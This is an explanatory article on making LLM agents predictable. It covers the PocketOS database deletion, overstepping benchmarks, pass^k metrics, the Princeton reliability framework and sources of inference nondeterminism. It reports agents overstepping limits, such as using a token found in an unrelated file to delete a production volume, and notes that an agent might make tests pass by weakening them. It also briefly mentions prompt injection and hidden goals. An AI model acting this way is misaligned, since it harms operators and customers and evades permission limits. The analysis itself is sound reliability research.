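# Tuning LLM agents while they run: predictable outcomes and fewer unintended actions

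## What is an LLM agent, and what can be adjusted while it runs?

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with ordinary software. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. An agent can produce text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, but it can also edit files, query databases, cancel bookings and send requests to other companies' servers, often using the passwords and access keys of whoever started it.

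Two problems make agents less reliable. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps and reach a different result, and agents occasionally do things nobody asked for. The company that trained the model can try to reduce both problems by training it further. Most people who operate agents rent the model and cannot do that, so they can only change what is adjustable while the agent is running.

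### The agent loop

The ordinary software around the model is its scaffold, or harness. It supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and executes the actions the model chooses. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles a text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function such as reading a file. If the response is a tool call, the scaffold runs the function, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

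Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer documentation. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which is a code file. The model makes a tool call to run the project's tests, and the scaffold returns output showing three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file. Next, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run. All three tests now pass, and the model writes a final message reporting this.

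A run is one such attempt, from the request to the closing message, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions in it. The scaffold doesn't determine that sequence. In another run, the model might read the files before testing anything, or get the tests to pass by weakening them.

The model's context is all the text it can see when it chooses its next action. Codex re-sends the whole conversation with every request, as Bolin explains, so the model retains only what the scaffold sends it. The context has a maximum length, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. When the text grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that its software re-inserts with every request.

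### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that its customers depended on, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying things out, when it ran into a credential mismatch (login details that did not match). It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage in which the hosting company, Railway, kept the data. For that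 it needed an access token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's systems also accepted it for other operations, including deletion. Railway's server required no confirmation, and the volume was deleted within nine seconds of the agent's single request.

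Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be lost too. When Crane published the account on 25 April, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. In early coverage, The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* reported significant gaps in the data, and Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months. But on 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). An ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), cites both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in contact.

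Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable, although Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The missing delay had already affected a customer who reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the same request was immediate and permanent. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

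PocketOS was lucky that its data was deleted in a way Railway could reverse. Another customer, who had erased data from inside a database, later asked for the same help on Railway's forum, in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply said the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume and Railway keeps snapshots to protect against that.

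Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, the narrowest limited to one environment in one project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab does not describe one that could only change domains. A token for managing the production site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the production volume.

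It is less clear what instructions the agent had. Crane says that the project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, but the post quotes rules only as they appear in the agent's output. One bans guessing, and another forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so that rule, read literally, does not cover a request to a hosting company.

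The story became famous for the agent's "confession." When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the model generated a reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated every principle it had. This reply came from a context that already included the deletion and Crane's question. An admission of fault is a likely continuation of such a context, whatever led to the deletion. Anyone with the logs can check the reply's claims about the rules and the request. But the claim about guessing is not a record of the model's processing before the call, and it is not evidence of a motive.

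### Four causes of unintended actions

The deletion was an unintended action, meaning one that the user or operator did not ask for and would not have approved, whatever the agent's reason. The reason still matters for prevention. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguished four causes.

One cause of unintended actions is overeager initiative. The agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would approve. In a case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions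 in a file, a web page or a tool's output to divert the agent from the user's task. Lastly, the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it.

Overeager initiative and honest mistakes deserve the most attention from ordinary operators, because a harmless request can lead to either, without an attacker or a hostile model. Anthropic tuned Claude Code's action classifier, a second model that judges proposed actions, to these two causes because it had real examples of them. In one, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The PocketOS deletion seems to combine the two causes. The agent used a credential it happened to find, which is one of Anthropic's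 examples of overeager behaviour, and if the model mistook the volume for a staging volume, it also made an honest mistake about what the deletion would affect.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures overeager actions on harmless tasks. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agent products deleted the backup. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. *SNARE* (2026) uses scenarios built to draw out the same behaviour, and found it in 19.51% of runs across four agents and five models. Both benchmarks select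 situations that encourage overstepping, so their rates are probably well above those in everyday work.

### Where an operator can intervene

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces from a given context. Adjustment at run time leaves the weights alone and changes what surrounds the model. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one scaffold and 27.7% in another, which suggests how much the surroundings can matter. The scaffolds differ in several respects, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference was responsible, although Qu and colleagues point to how readily each scaffold lets actions through.

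An operator can intervene at six points in the loop:

- The way the model generates its next step is open to adjustment, for instance through a setting for how much it reasons before it responds.
- The operator can change what the context contains, by rewriting instructions, adding notes from earlier runs or clearing out old tool output.
- The agent can work from a plan, which either the model writes for itself (Codex has a tool for this) or a person lays down beforehand.
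- The operator decides which tools and credentials are within the agent's reach.
- Before a tool call executes, the scaffold can check it, with a fixed rule (a gate) or with an action classifier.
- The operator can set when the agent must stop and ask a person, or stop altogether because it has used up its steps or its money.

Even a crude setting, such as a limit on turns through the loop, changes what an agent can do. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, a limit of two turns would have ended the run before the agent edited anything.

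Course slides from UT Austin reduce permission systems to two questions: what the agent can access and when it must ask permission. PocketOS handled both poorly, because the token gave the agent access to production and nothing required the agent to ask before using it.

### Instructions and restrictions

An operator who wants an agent never to delete a database can give the model a written instruction or impose a restriction that makes deletion requests fail. An instruction makes the deletion less likely, but the model may still fail to follow it. Software enforces a restriction whatever the model generates. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't affect what the software allows. Crane came to the same view after the deletion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." The rules in the PocketOS project were instructions, whereas a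 token without the power to delete and the 48-hour delay would both have been restrictions.

Clear instructions can reduce overstepping. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, and in 17.1% when that passage was removed and everything else stayed the same. But users seldom spell out what is off limits, and a clean result on short tests does not carry over to every long, messy task. *ContextCov* (2026), a study of the instruction files that more than 60,000 public software projects now keep for agents, distinguishes two ways they fail. Some rules are missing or too vague to apply, which may be true of the git rule at PocketOS. Agents also break clear rules, for example because the rules conflict with what the agent finds in the project or because a long context dilutes them.

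As a conversation grows, an LLM agent may become less likely to follow prohibitions than other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which models received eight rules near the start of a conversation. As the conversation grew, the models followed the rules that forbade something less reliably, but they kept following the rules that required something. The rules were arbitrary ones about formatting and style, which makes violations easy to count, but the experiments don't show whether a ban on deleting data would weaken in the same way.

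Developers nonetheless leave much to instructions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined the conditions that agent systems place on their calls to a model. The systems enforced 78% of these conditions in code. For 67% of the conditions belonging to the prompt, however, they only asked the model to comply and never checked that it did. These included 268 conditions that ordinary code could have checked, such as a limit on the length of a list. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" request. The paper accepts such text as guidance but objects to treating it as enforcement where a hard check is available.

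A hard check is not always available. Code can compare a tool's name with a list, but it cannot easily tell whether "old branches" included the shared ones. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that conservative policies reduce risk but also make the agent less usable. A restriction also covers only the cases its author thought of. In Claude Code, a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push" misses the same operation written as "git -C . push". Anthropic tells users not to treat such rules as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox, which limits access to files and the network however the command is written. The PocketOS agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose program for contacting web servers, so a rule against the delete command in Railway's command-line tool would have missed it. A sandbox that refused connections to Railway would have stopped it.

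## How is an agent's predictability measured?

The usual way to test an agent is to run it once on each task in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a way of checking the results) and report the share it solves. That figure isn't much help to someone who has to rely on the agent. Suppose agent A always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B solves every task half the time. Both average 50%. An operator can give A the tasks it handles and keep the others for people. No task is safe to give to B, and one success is weak evidence that B will succeed at the same task again.

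Running each task five times distinguishes the two agents. A succeeds every time on 50% of tasks, while B does so on only about 3% (0.5 to the fifth power). *Beyond pass@1* (2026) identifies the same problem with a well-known metric from the evaluation group METR, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. A model might have that success rate because it follows a consistent strategy, or because it succeeds fully on some runs and fails catastrophically on others.

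### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. Testers average both over the tasks in the benchmark. For k = 1, both equal the average success rate. Pass@k is the relevant measure when somebody can pick out the good attempt and discard the others, as with code that has reliable tests. Pass^k is the better guide for an agent that issues refunds or cancels bookings, because every run has consequences.

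To estimate pass^k and pass@k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The standard estimate of pass^k for a task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c,k)/C(n,k).

Pass^3 and pass@3 can differ widely on the same runs. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Pass@3 is 1, because there were only two failures and every group of three therefore includes a success.

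Some papers use a simpler estimate. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 0.51 in this example instead of 0.47. This estimate is too high on average, because raising to a power exaggerates lucky samples more than unlucky ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and used the simpler estimate, which put the pass^20 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 11.75%. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The simpler estimate is higher because it adds 0.36 for a task solved 19 times out of 20, which the count of 44 leaves out.

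The standard estimate can also mislead when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% from the same 8 successes in 10 runs and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent really succeeds 80% of the time and the runs are independent, that chance is about 17%. The estimate is correct on average but very noisy for a single task. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. The estimate becomes reliable when testers average it over many tasks or do many more runs than k.

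The average success rate on a benchmark isn't enough to calculate pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests. According to *Beyond pass@1*, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, but in all eight runs only 25% of the time. A model with a 61% chance on every task would have managed about 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others much less often. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that even for a single task, multiplying the success rate by itself is valid only if the runs are independent. They aren't if, say, one server outage affects several of them.

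More recent agents still show large gaps between solving a task once and solving it every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the open-weight model Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked only fifth by average success (58.3%) but second by pass^20 (46.9%), so an operator who needs the same job to work every night might choose a different model than average success would suggest. For coding agents, *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that scores fell two- to threefold between pass@3 and pass^3. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36% for one strong agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

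### The Princeton framework

Pass^k depends only on whether runs succeed. τ-bench, for instance, determines success by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one. An agent that skips the identity check and then makes the right booking change passes, even though an impostor could have exploited the missing check. The operator may also care about the steps the agent took, what the run cost, and how severe the failures were.

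In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) offer a wider set of twelve measures across four dimensions, based on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess reliability. Consistency is how alike repeated runs are. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results. Predictability, which they define more narrowly than in ordinary speech, is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

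| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between two runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between two runs' action sequences |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation divided by mean, for cost, time and so on |
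| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with altered data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
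| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a violation |

The outcome consistency formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure. This variance is p(1 − p), and it is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². Agent A scores 1 on every task, and agent B scores 0. (The conference version of the paper corrects a mistake in this calculation that readers spotted in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from the preprint may differ.)

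An agent that always fails has p = 0, and (0 − 1)² is 1, so it gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The team intended this, because they wanted to separate reliability from capability, and an agent that always fails is consistent. But if an update takes an agent from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, though most users would welcome the update. The score is therefore of little use unless the success rate is reported with it.

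Using only a few runs also distorts the score. Agent B should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five have the same result by luck, so its average score would be 0.2.

The framework compares the trajectories of every pair of runs of the same task, so five runs give ten pairs. Suppose a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests in one run, and in another runs the tests, reads the file and edits it. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between their action distributions, is 0 and the score for the mix is 1. The score for order is lower because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes, removing the test step from one end and inserting it at the other. Dividing two by the sequence length of three gives a distance of 2/3 and a score of 1/3.

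An operator can learn little about unintended actions from either number. The mix-of-actions score counts types of action, so deleting a test volume and deleting the production volume could count as the same action. Doing the actions in a different order can also be harmless, or even a sign that the agent adapts to what it finds.

The resource score covers only successful runs. If four runs of a task cost $1 each and the fifth costs $6, the mean and the standard deviation are both $2, so their ratio is 1 and the score is e^(−1), or about 0.37.

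### Calibration and discrimination

To measure predictability in the framework's narrow sense, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded, on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. The researchers sort the tasks into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, weight each gap by the bin's share of the tasks, and subtract the sum from 1. The score is 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |success rate − confidence|, where n_b is the number of tasks in a bin and N is the total.

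A perfectly calibrated agent can still give confidence reports that don help a user find its failures. Two agents might each succeed on seven tasks out of ten. The first reports 70% confidence every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which three tasks failed. The second reports 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures. Its calibration is worse, at about 0.88, but a user who checks everything below 50% will catch every failure.

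Discrimination measures this ability to tell successes from failures. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one successful and one failed task, in which the agent had higher confidence in the successful one. The second agent scores 1, while guessing would score about 0.5. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 0.79 for the agent that always reports 70% and 0.97 for the second agent.

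The confidence report comes after the run, so it can help a person decide which results to check but can't prevent an action like the PocketOS deletion. It also covers only success or failure, and an operator might want to know in advance which files an agent will change or how much money it will spend.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. They also used airline tasks with a simulated customer from τ-bench, keeping only 26 of the original 50 because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Wrong answer keys distort calibration as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task correctly and says so will look overconfident. Calibration improved noticeably on the cleaned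 set.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The team set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero where a model allowed it. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, such as "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?". They also changed date formats and field names in the tools' data, and made tools fail at random. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had broken rules, for instance by refunding the wrong amount or changing a booking without permission.

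Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed tools and narrow range of actions make consistent behaviour easier, but they acknowledge that other differences between the benchmarks may be responsible.

The measures behind the average vary considerably. Calibration and rule compliance improved noticeably. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, with incorrect charges and refunds the most common. Claude models were generally the best calibrated. On GAIA, however, models became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at identifying which answers were wrong (discrimination). Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but from a low base. For most models,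 setting aside the least confident results was no better than setting aside results at random.

Outcome consistency remained low for all models, including the newest. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but perform them in a different order, a pattern the paper calls "what but not when". Their use of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes, which largely determine the bill) and computing power also varied a lot, particularly on GAIA.

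Rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. Most of the leading models handled it well on τ-bench, but the same kind of rewording markedly reduced the performance of several of them on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and the error then grows.

By contrast, most agents scored close to the maximum when tools failed, but the test exposed them to few faults. The test software picked 20% of tool calls for a fault, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each of those calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive attempts. Only about one fault in ten would persist through all three retries, so an agent would see an error in roughly 2% of its calls. In a run of 20 calls, it would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing any error. The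 high scores therefore don't show that agents cope well when a service is down for an hour.

Surprisingly, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The scoring formula may also contribute, since a weak model that fails the same tasks every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. The paper gives this explanation for some models whose consistency rose on GAIA's hardest questions. To know how much each explanation accounts for, we would need to compare small and large models on tasks that both can sometimes solve.

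*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the measures in a different setting, which is useful because the Princeton study used only one scaffold per benchmark. It ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the Codex scaffold on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Agents reported lower confidence when they had met more errors running commands, but the number of errors was unrelated to whether they succeeded, so an agent whose commands all ran smoothly could report high confidence in a wrong answer.

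### Humanity's First Exam

Models newer than those in the Princeton study also do worse when they have to be right every time. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them (*Humanity's First Exam*). The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. In the strictest test, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts at each, 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

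The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict test. Each of the 18 models solved more families at least once than it solved every time, with differences ranging from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Faisal reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on whole families.

Astra's two figures show that its errors cluster in a minority of families. If the errors were spread evenly and independently over the questions, Astra would get 16 out of 16 only about 70% of the time, but it does so 92.4% of the time. Astra therefore resembles agent A more than agent B. This is encouraging because clustered errors are easier to tolerate, provided that the operator can find out which kinds of question cause them.

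There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to agents. Kelly and colleagues deliberately left out tools and multi-step tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little to an agent that works on text and databases. They also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Human raters made mistakes too. According to Faisal, they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than Astra's score. They would presumably score lower if they had to answer 16 times without a mistake.

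### Weaknesses of the measures

The Princeton results come from only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. With 26 tasks, a single task that goes from five successes to three lowers outcome consistency by almost four percentage points. Using one scaffold per benchmark is also a serious limitation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of overstepping varied widely between scaffolds in the tests by Qu and colleagues. A model's score in one scaffold may not apply to the agent that an operator runs.

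The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement, and the team leaves comparison with human verdicts to future work. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is much less capable than the newest models it was judging. It might miss subtle violations in their work, and part of the measured improvement in compliance would then not be real. The τ-bench success scores don't have this problem, because ordinary code compares the database with the correct result.

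The overall reliability score is also open to debate, because it is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and different weights would give a different ranking. The Brier score alone represents predictability. Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that varies its route may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight whatever doesn't suit their application. This is reasonable, but it means that no single score can rank agents by reliability for every operator.

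The measures also depend partly on accuracy, although they were meant to be independent of it. An agent that knows its average success rate but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones gets a Brier score of 0.75 when it succeeds half the time and 0.91 when it succeeds 90% of the time. As models became more accurate, their reliability scores should therefore have risen almost automatically. Outcome consistency can fall as accuracy rises, because models that used to fail a task every time now solve it sometimes. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, so the individual measures are better evidence than the overall trend.

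My biggest reservation would apply to any average: it can hide rare, severe harm.

The safety score is 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score), or 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The severity weights are 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that behaves perfectly on 99 tasks out of 100 and destroys a database on the last scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits four minor violations in 100 tasks. Few operators would regard the two as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because averaging can hide rare, severe failures, and they advise treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint. However, the safety score is itself an average and has the same problem.

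Testing may miss rare events. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, a test of 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) has only about a 12% chance of catching it. Even 130 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean runs, on tasks that resemble the agent's real work. This is a problem for any organisation that wants to set a minimum score before deployment. Aviation certification, which Rabanser and colleagues hold up as a model, aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

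The paper also argues that its measures could have given early warning of well-known incidents, including a 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. It matches each incident to a suitable measure after the fact. This shows that the measures cover the right kinds of failure, but not that a test of practical size would have caught these incidents.

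### Does capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that succeeds at every task is consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. If models keep improving, greater capability might therefore make them reliable, and these measurements would no longer be needed.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this objection is correct for a perfectly accurate agent. They compare it to saying that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, since no group can suffer more errors than another when there are none. But they consider the objection irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can differ as agents A and B do. One fails on a fixed set of tasks, which developers can investigate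 and operators can avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time.

The reply is convincing for agents working near the limit of their ability. Many people will use agents this way, because users tend to hand over harder work as agents improve. The objection is stronger for easy, routine tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra had both the highest single-try accuracy and the highest strict score in Humanity's First Exam. An operator with a narrow, well-tested job may find that a better model removes most of the inconsistency.

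An agent with perfect accuracy on a benchmark can still behave unpredictably or take unintended actions, because the benchmark checks only part of what it does. The agent could reach the correct final state in every run but take a different route each time, spend ten times as much on some runs as on others, skip an identity check, or delete a file that the benchmark doesn't check.

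## Why does the same agent act differently on the same task?

An agent can act differently on the same task for five main reasons. The software that serves the model picks words partly at random. Even without that randomness, small rounding differences in the arithmetic can change a word. The environment may differ between runs, and the instructions may have more than one reasonable reading. The task may also allow several plans, some of which fail more often than others.

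### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token with score z_i has probability e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

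Small chances of a difference add up over a run. If two runs have a 1% chance of differing at each token, the chance that they still match after 500 tokens is less than 1%. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) examined 60,000 runs by coding agents, which used three open-weight models and two scaffolds to fix 500 reported software bugs. With the model DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, half of the pairs of runs that diverged had done so by the fifth token. Even at temperature 0, half of such pairs had diverged by token 56.

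Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other, which suggests that random exploration helped it find solutions. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at either setting. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark ten times, the scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual temperature.

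Many operators can no longer control the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the setting. It warns that a request to Sonnet 5 that includes the setting will succeed, but the setting will have no effect.

### Numerical differences at temperature zero

If the software always takes the top-scoring token, the same request should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why it usually doesn't. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1.

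Generating text from a language model normally involves no operation whose result depends on which core of the graphics chip finishes first. The unpredictable order in which cores finish was a popular explanation for the differences in behavior, but the lab points out that a graphics chip can multiply the same two matrices 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time.

Servers group requests from different users into a batch because this uses the chip more efficiently. The size of the batch varies with how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. The routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work according to the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one long sum among several cores and then add their partial results. This changes the order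 of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

The resulting differences are tiny and change a token only when the top two scores are nearly equal, but a long response has many chances for that to happen. The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen3 model at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

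### The cost of identical outputs

The lab's fix made the model slower. A server with one graphics chip, running a smaller Qwen3 model, took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests normally and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant kernels. An improved kernel cut this to 42 seconds, and the lab had not tried hard to optimise the rest.

This approach slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang, a widely used serving program, and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the rate fell to 415. The paper's system instead generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups with a fixed order of additions. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to that point and continues from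 there. The checking slows only the requests that need repeatable output, and more than half of those never have to go back.

*CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size, so that the standard kernels always divide the work in the same way. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most promising results on speed in *Detent*. They observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the few values that determine which kernel is used. Generating a token then takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and another serving program, vLLM.

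That speed depends on tuning the system for the expected traffic. In the worst case, the system took 4.17 times as long with settings for the wrong kind of traffic as with the right ones. The outputs also match only when the model, hardware and software version are the same. Operators who rent a model can't install any of these systems themselves, so they depend on the provider.

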